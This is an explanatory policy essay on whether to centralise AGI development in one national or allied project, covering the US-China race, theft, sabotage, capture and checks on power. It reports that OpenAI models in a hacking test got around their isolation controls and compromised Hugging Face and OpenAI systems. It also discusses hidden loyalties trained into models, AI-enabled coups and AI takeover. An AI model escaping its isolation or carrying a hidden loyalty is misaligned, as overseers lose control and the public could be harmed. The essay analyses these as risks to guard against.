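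It is less clear whether China wants to win a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. Chinese leaders do not talk or act, at least in public, as if they were trying to get there first. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is seeking superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if officials fear falling behind. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

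What Chinese officials say is weak evidence of China's aims, because a government with a secret programme would also look calm in public. Chinese companies' practice of publishing the weights of their best models is better evidence, because a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably forbid it. But publishing also helps companies that are behind to win users, and Beijing could end the practice at any time. On balance, the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' view of China's present aims. It is a much weaker guide to what China would do after an American merger, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

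If China joined a shared project, it would gain access to the strongest models and some protection against being dominated by them. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could undermine a country's nuclear deterrent by locating its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by helping a rival build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, but a government might not want to rely on them to protect its deterrent. In return, China would have to give up independent frontier development and let foreigners inspect its datacentres. Under Forethought's coalition plan, it would also be a minority shareholder in a project run from Washington.

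The US and China have agreed on something much smaller. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi 2026) reports that officials had discussed notifying each other when an incident reached the level of a national security risk. Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not limit what AI systems either country may train.

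### How a merger could shorten the lead

In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider several ways a merger could affect the race with China. The first favors merging, because pooling the American companies' chips would speed up American development and lengthen the lead. With a longer lead, the project could go slowly later, when AI is passing from human level to superintelligence and safety work is most valuable.

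Several other effects could cancel this gain:

- A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer independent teams could mean fewer new ideas.
- China might merge its own developers in response, and might do so faster and more efficiently than the United States.
- China might try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.
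- American leaders who had promised to beat China might refuse to pause, even with a longer lead.
- China might try harder to steal the model weights.

An example shows how small a Chinese response would be enough. Suppose that at their present pace American developers would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese developers in 31. These timelines and the percentages in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | United States arrives | China arrives | Lead |
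|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Merger makes the US 20% faster | 20 | 31 | 11 |
| Bureaucracy halves the gain, to 10% | 21.8 | 31 | 9.2 |
| China also becomes 10% faster | 21.8 | 28.2 | 6.4 |
| China becomes 20% faster | 21.8 | 25.8 | 4 |

When both countries speed up by 10 percent, the lead falls below its original seven months, because everything happens sooner. Tests that depend on human judgement still take as long as before, but the project has less time for them. China needs to speed up by only about 8 percent to cancel the benefit of the merger.

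Whether China could keep up by merging its own AI projects depends partly on how many chips it has. A merger would not give it more, and export controls may leave it with fewer to pool. It could still combine its companies' staff and discoveries, or move chips from serving customers to training new models. Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralising Western development would probably intensify the race with China. They say they could be wrong if, for example, China has poor access to computing power, because a Western merger would then lengthen the American lead.

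The worry about a promise to win has better evidence. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*). He also said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). A president who founded a project on those terms would find it awkward to announce a six-month halt. But Trump agreed to the incident channel with China in the same week, so his public language does not rule out a bargain.

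### Stealing the project's work

If someone stole the project's model weights, its lead over them would shrink to the time they needed to get the model running. At first glance, a merger should make theft harder. There would be fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. The project would also have more money and closer help from the government's security services.

Hadshar and Davidson raise three doubts about whether a single project would be more secure. Some weak points grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project might be more exposed than several smaller ones. A single project would also be a more attractive target, and rivals might attack it before its defences were finished. And the government could protect separate companies as well, either by providing security or by making it a condition of doing business. They think a merger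 would probably do more to keep weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

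OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion, so the incident does not show that China could steal a project's weights. It does suggest that a merger would solve only part of the problem, because the project would still run powerful models on its own machines. The project would need to isolate those models better before it could count on keeping a lead. Separate companies already need the same protection.

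### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would act before a state could build superintelligence. Those rivals would face domination if the state succeeded and perhaps catastrophe if it lost control, and would tolerate neither. They could spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, openly attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its datacentres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that no state gains by bidding for a monopoly, since each can expect this treatment.

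They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because China would almost certainly notice it. They would rather governments rely on deterrence and keep chips and model weights away from terrorists. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

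Some researchers doubt that the threat is believable. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They cite similar doubts from Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at RAND, and from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous than bombing, but experts disagree about whether they could stop a determined project.

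Rivals would also find it hard to decide when to act. Inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, and estimates of what a system can do are often wrong, so a rival might strike at a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed changes that he thinks the scheme needs to meet the conditions for deterrence.

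Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues point out that this makes preventive war less likely for now, but it also means leaders underestimate the risk of losing control. Their attitude could change quickly if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to prevent a decisive shift in power.

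These replies weaken the claim that sabotage would reliably prevent a bid for monopoly, but sabotage would still be a danger to a national project. An attack that fails to stop the project could still start a war, and covert damage to a training run might leave the model with faults that its developers don't notice. A merger would also signal such a bid more clearly than commercial competition does, and if it moved the country's frontier computing to a few secure sites, an attacker would have fewer targets to hit. Placing datacentres in several allied countries would make them harder to destroy, since an attacker would have to fight all those countries, but it would also give spies more places to look.

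Sabotage also threatens the plan to use a lead as a bargaining tool. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could get well ahead and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack while the United States built its lead, and would then give in without unacceptable losses.

### Allies, departing companies and open models

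Allies left out of a national project would have less hardware than China and less reason to attack. They could soon build a laboratory some way behind the frontier, like the one CFG proposes for Europe. The June order that cut every foreigner off from two Anthropic models gave them a reason to try, since it applied to friendly countries too. In September, French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, Xinhua reports.

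Allies that joined would get access to better systems than they could build and some influence over how the project used them. They depend on American chips, so Washington could hold back a rival laboratory. But the United States depends on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms to make those chips. If these countries stopped supplying machines and parts, the project's existing datacentres would keep running, and the shortage would mainly affect later expansion. Threatening to cut off supplies would therefore give these allies leverage in negotiations over a project that needs years of new hardware, but much less if AGI is months away.

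A company that disliked the terms of a national project might try to move abroad. It could bring its researchers and copy its model weights, but it would have to leave its datacentres behind. Building a new one at frontier scale has taken about four months at the fastest, and American officials could forbid chipmakers to supply it. Those officials have already used export law to keep finished models from foreigners. The company could therefore lose much of its lead by moving, unless its new host already had a large datacentre it could use.

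A company that stayed would gain public money and access to its former competitors' chips and discoveries, but lose its independence. Governments would find it harder to stop a slower kind of departure, in which researchers take foreign jobs one at a time. Those researchers would have many places to go, since Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A coalition with many members would leave fewer countries outside the project than a national project would.

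Most users of open-weight models could not train a frontier system, so they do not set the pace of the race. But they can adapt a published model to their own purposes, and nobody can recall the copies. If the project held back a dangerous capability for a year but a published model had it after four months, the public would face the danger after four months.

Users of open models have no organisation that could join a project. The project could reduce demand for open models by offering these users cheap access to its own, but that would not satisfy people who want a model that nobody can monitor or switch off. To stop new releases, governments would have to restrain the developers. An American project could forbid Amazon to release a successor to its Ergo model, but it would need the Chinese government's help to stop Moonshot. The project could also keep its best systems private, which would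 slow imitators because they could no longer query those systems and learn from the answers. Everyone else would lose the use of those systems too.

### Bringing holdouts in or holding them back

The gentlest approach is to share the benefits by promising outsiders money and access to the project's models, so that they have less to fear from its success. Hadshar and Davidson propose a stronger version as a way to stop any leading project from gaining overwhelming power. The leader would have to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one, where "effective" means adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This would reassure rivals that they were not far behind, but it would also shorten the lead that the project needs for a pause. A promise to share also loses its value if the project can break it once it no longer needs anyone's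 cooperation.

Sharing safety methods would not end a race, but it would make one less deadly, and rivals could agree to it more easily than to a treaty. No state benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think similar collaboration on AI might succeed even if every attempt at a treaty fails, and they suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums as a first step.

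Control over chips works well against departing companies and small states. It is less certain to hold back China, because the United States has repeatedly loosened its own restrictions, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips there under certain conditions. A coalition would have to forgo such sales for years, while the restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to improve.

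Monitoring computing power lets a project find out whether it has a hidden rival. Large datacentres are hard to conceal, but inspectors must also learn what the chips inside are doing, and states may not accept such close inspection. Better algorithms will also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that outsiders will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Monitoring therefore only delays rivals, and a project would have to use that time to learn how to make such systems safe.

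Sanctions are the harshest tool short of force, but a large country can retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Wu reports that more than a year later the White House was still working to restore normal shipments. Sanctions would hurt a small country more, but using them against an ally could break up the group that controls the supply of chips.

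Punishment can also backfire by making a holdout more afraid of the project. In Armstrong's model of the race, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the rival's enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If sanctions lengthened the lead to 0.5 but raised enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would rise to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a project would want to pair any restriction with an offer the holdout believed.

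### Two proposals in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission asked for stronger international oversight of AI. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

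Another country had signed the call by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), but the United States and China did not take part, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026). Of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposed coalition, only Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands were original signatories. The signatories asked only for a study of an inspectorate. None of them has a company that sets the pace at the frontier, so they could not slow the race by restraining themselves.

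OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. It wants the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). The technical standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human help (*OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts to develop*, 2026, in The News International). AI safety institutes around the world would work through an American centre in the Commerce Department. According to Curi, they would agree on how to classify, track and report incidents, both in testing and after release.

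Both proposals would leave the companies separate, and they differ mainly in who would be in charge. The leaders' statement would give countries without frontier companies a place in the new institution, while OpenAI's plan would put an American agency at the centre. OpenAI has an interest in rules it helps write, and Curi expects industry recommendations to strongly influence how Washington deals with China on AI risk.

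The day after both proposals appeared, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Later that week António Costa, the president of the European Council, said the UN should have a central role in setting standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). OpenAI's plan might suit Washington better, but China has little reason to accept standards coordinated by the department that restricts its access to chips. A shared AGI project would face the same dispute over who leads, and it would require its members to give up far more than an inspectorate would.

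## Who would control the project

The leaders of a single AGI project would decide what the first AGI does and whose orders it follows. If one group captured the project, its control would be hard to undo, because opponents could not turn to another developer of equal strength.

Nobody has built AGI or seized a country with AI, so writers on capture rely mainly on argument and analogy. Their work can show how capture might happen and which safeguards look weak, but not how likely it is. A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic adds some real evidence, though Anthropic had competitors and its models fell short of AGI.

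### Four kinds of capture

| Who captures the project | How they could do it | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|
| A head of government or small group | Order the AI to serve them personally | Staff, soldiers and judges |
| The security services | Control who sees the project's work | Legislators and judges with full access |
| The dominant member state | Outvote its partners or ignore them | Partners that control chips or keys |
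| The contractor | Threaten to withhold its staff's knowledge | Rival suppliers and expert officials |

A head of government could capture a national project simply by giving orders, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone.

The security services could gain control of the project less openly. A project that must keep out foreign spies needs officers to vet its staff and restrict information, and those officers could also limit what legislators learn. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos used this kind of power to keep Joseph Rotblat from explaining why he left. The security services might want a permanent surveillance system rather than a dictatorship.

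The risk from a dominant member is clearest in Forethought's plan for a US-led coalition. Forethought wants no single country to control superintelligence, yet its plan gives the United States a majority of the votes. It argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because any one democratic leader is unlikely to want to be a dictator and most of them are even less likely to want it at once. If each of nine leaders had an independent one-in-ten chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be about one in 1,100. But this protection depends on roughly equal votes. If one country can pass ordinary decisions alone, the chance that a would-be dictator controls those decisions is one in ten, the same as in a national project.

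A contractor's power comes from what its staff know. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard treats a government takeover as a problem of coercion and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and never fully write down. A government can seize chips and model weights, but it can't easily force researchers to do their best work. If they left, the project could lose its lead, so the contractor could demand money, a say over the AI's behaviour or protection from oversight.

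### Why one project concentrates power

In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson give three reasons why a merger would concentrate power.

1. No rival could expose abuse, or put pressure on the project to show customers that its AI serves them and not its maker.

2. The public would have less access to advanced AI. A company with competitors has to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, or its customers will leave. A monopolist could keep its best systems for itself. Everyone else would then have weaker tools for running their own lives, and also for checking what the project was doing.

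3. The project would be closer to the executive. A president has limited time and staff, and can supervise one project more closely than five. The project would gain the government's resources, and the two would become less able to restrain each other.

Companies' ties to the executive can also grow without a merger. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A merger would add less to the concentration of power if ties like these had already increased it.

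A merger would also add little if training became so expensive that the market left only one developer anyway. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this will happen. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopoly.

They tentatively conclude that centralising Western development would do more harm than good, because it would increase the risk of a coup and a permanent dictatorship. They expect only a small safety benefit, given China's likely response and the option of regulating Western companies instead. They stress that they are very uncertain, and think that doing either arrangement well matters more than the number of projects.

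Whether a merger is worthwhile depends partly on how likely AI systems are to seize control from people. Hadshar and Davidson put that risk below 10 percent, but they have not modelled the trade-off in detail. In an illustrative case, a merger cuts the takeover risk by a fifth, and a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as an AI takeover. If the takeover risk starts at 10 percent, the merger removes 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4 points to the risk of dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 40 percent, the merger removes 8 points, and the limit rises to 16. People who agree about the risk of dictatorship can therefore disagree about a merger because they estimate the takeover risk differently.

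### When AI replaces the people who might refuse

A leader who tries to seize power illegally needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems can fight, spy and administer a country, a leader who controls them needs far fewer people.

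Suppose a plan needs 20 officers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal would expose it. The chance that all 20 obey is 12 percent. If AI does the work of 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all obey is 59 percent. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their choices are not independent, but the example shows why the number of participants matters.

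Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a small group could gain such control. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that obey them instead of the law. A few insiders could train a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they help build. Or the group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

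A single project would make the last two methods easier because no competing developer would have systems of similar strength, and fewer outside experts could find a hidden loyalty.

A project freed from racing could use that freedom to perfect its control over AI, but it would still need to settle who had that control. Better alignment could even make this problem worse. An AI that reliably does what its controllers intend is safer if they mean well, but it would also help them more dependably if they attempted a coup.

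The argument is plausible, but it assumes that AI can replace most of the people a coup needs. Human workers can still refuse wherever armed forces and government offices depend on them. The argument also assumes that people would refuse unlawful orders often enough for their absence to matter. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some evidence on that second assumption.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

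In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing. It also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough to address its concerns about surveillance, because lawmakers wrote existing law without AI's abilities in mind.

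On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 27 February to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. According to an article in Lawfare, the act's powers of compulsion were meant for steel mills and tank factories and are an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards.

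Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found enough evidence that the restrictions on Claude and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

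The law is still unsettled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

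The dispute supports Hadshar and Davidson's fear of close ties to the executive, since officials tried to punish Anthropic for setting limits. A developer inside a national project would find it harder to set any. But competition did not protect the limits either, because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Companies competing for government contracts may try to win them by setting fewer limits.

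Competition helped make the conflict public. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In a merged project, they would have worked for the same organisation as Anthropic's staff, and secrecy rules might have kept them quiet.

Officials at several agencies also complied with Trump's order the same day, and State Department staff received messages "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Dropping a supplier is much less serious than helping a coup, so this is weak evidence of what officials would do in a real crisis. But it suggests that few people refuse an order that looks routine, even if a judge later finds it unlawful. A leader who captured a project through many such orders might meet little resistance.

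The concern on the government's side of the case is that a contractor could gain control over government decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that accountable officials should decide how to fight wars. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits.

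Judge Lin found little support for the fear of sabotage. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not change it, shut it down or see how the department used it. But the government did depend on Anthropic. Hegseth required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months during the changeover, and by April officials were discussing how to use its new Mythos model. The department could plan to replace Anthropic because other suppliers were available. A government with a single AGI project would have no other supplier, so it would have more reason to fear its contractor.

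Addressing one of these fears can worsen the other. A contractor that can refuse orders is a check on a president, but its executives could use the same power to dictate policy.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

Private development could also leave a few people with enormous power, as Ackerman warns in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a more detailed argument, starting from the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes the world's government in practice.

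Somebody has to decide what an AGI should do when its instructions are unclear, and who may change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems it helps to build. If AI improved itself fast enough, the board could soon be far ahead of everyone else. It might automate the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building superintelligence. The board could give this power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought admits that this is speculative and depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether one project can achieve it alone.

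If a company built AGI first, its chief executive or its corporate governance would control the AGI by default. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once AGI gave the executive enough power. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, and corporate governance was not designed to restrain a ruler.

Forethought nevertheless thinks a company is less likely than a government to become a world government, because the company's government has an army and can take over if officials see the danger in time. But they would then be creating a government project in a hurry and without foreign partners, so Forethought would rather they plan one in advance.

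Government projects also have a weakness, because nobody at home can restrain a government with the force that a government can use to restrain a company. Forethought suggests including several governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. But outsiders would be less able to oppose a coalition, because it would have more military power than one country and could control the whole supply of advanced chips. Its safety would therefore depend heavily on the members' ability to restrain one another.

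Forethought would limit control to democracies, partly because the United States would probably reject a global vote. It also thinks most of the benefit of sharing control comes from avoiding rule by one person. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by a few dozen at most. But the number of people represented is not evidence that their governments would use the project on their behalf or treat the unrepresented majority fairly.

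Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 percent did. The lower share is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies, but it is still nearly a third, so the members would probably need strong protection against one another too.

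The arrangement would be temporary, because people could design better permanent institutions after more thought and with AI's help. Votes would be weighted, and the weights would be fixed so that no country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Forethought argues only that the possibility of world government makes these features more attractive, not that they are best overall.

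The two Forethought notes differ mainly in their predictions of what would happen without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson think outside oversight, cheap access to nearly the best models and compulsory sales of older model weights could stop any company from pulling far ahead. If they are right, several regulated companies would spread power more widely than a coalition would. If such measures failed, one company or country would end up in control anyway, and a planned coalition would probably be safer.

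### What would make the project obey

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power. They had seen no plan that came close to answering this. Checks are most likely to hold while the project still needs something from the people who enforce them, such as money, chips or staff.

**Laws and oversight boards.** Hastings-Woodhouse's board and dissent channel would work only if the president respected their decisions or the courts could enforce them in time. The Anthropic dispute is discouraging on both counts. Congress had required the defense secretary, before designating a supplier, to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth asserted that none was, but nothing in the record showed what other measures the department had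 considered. The department conceded making procedural errors.

The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case, partly because the country was fighting a war. Judge Lin's full ruling came six months after Trump's order, long enough for AI's time horizon to more than triple on METR's trend. A court moving at that pace might rule against an AGI project only after the project had become too strong to control.

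Congress could keep more power by controlling the project's money. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting the project's right to earn income, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. A project that could not sell anything would have to keep asking Congress for funds, and Congress could refuse if the project hid information from it. This would work until the project's AI could obtain resources without Congress.

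Forethought suggests banning the AI from being loyal to one country. The project could also train it to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the restraint lost when AI replaces people who might have refused. A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of use, whereas Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its contract with the Pentagon. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency had to get the problem fixed.

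But Anthropic fixed it promptly, which shows that this remedy is weak too. Whoever controls the training can train a model to stop refusing. To prevent that, outsiders would have to approve each model and confirm that the project was using the approved version.

Inspectors would also have to check the project's models for hidden loyalties. The Defense Department and cloud providers test each Claude model before use with prompts that imitate real tasks. Such tests can find open bias, but they could easily miss a loyalty that changes the model's behaviour only during a coup. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding one if they could examine the training data and the model's inner workings, and if they did not report to the project's leaders.

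**A project confined to pre-training.** Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to pre-training and testing for catastrophic risks. Pre-training, the most expensive part of development, is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Private companies would get access to models nearly as strong as the project's best, adapt them for customers and compete to sell them.

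In Davidson's more detailed version, at least six companies would do this work. Only the project could increase the scale of pre-training, so Western companies would not race at that stage. The project could not sell products, set monopoly prices or use its AI for political lobbying. The companies would notice quickly if the project stopped delivering models, and they would have the money and expertise to protest, so these limits would be easier to enforce than a general promise to serve the public.

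Even so, the project would keep the strongest models. Davidson would also let it turn them into AI researchers for its own work, which might make it need outsiders less and less. The companies could not easily tell whether the project was secretly using a model for something forbidden, and they might stay quiet about abuses to avoid losing access to the next model. A hidden loyalty in the original model could spread to every company's products, though several independent companies would be more likely to find it than one.

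The plan might also move the race to a later stage of training. If that stage adds a lot of capability, the companies would still have a reason to rush it. The government would have to test their finished products as well as the project's models, which would require much of the regulation that a merger was supposed to make unnecessary.

Other members could check the dominant member by each holding part of the key to the model, or by controlling chips. Neither check depends on the dominant member's goodwill, but both lose force once it has a working copy of the model and enough hardware. The other members would therefore need to agree in advance on what would make them act, because they would probably be too late if they waited for proof of a takeover.

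Forethought's draft treaty gives members a deadline for agreeing on permanent terms but sets no fallback if they miss it. The dominant member could then delay the talks to keep its control. The founders could discourage this by setting a fallback that the dominant member would dislike, such as equal votes for every founder. But the United States would be less willing to sign such a treaty, and a government that already controlled superintelligence might ignore the deadline.
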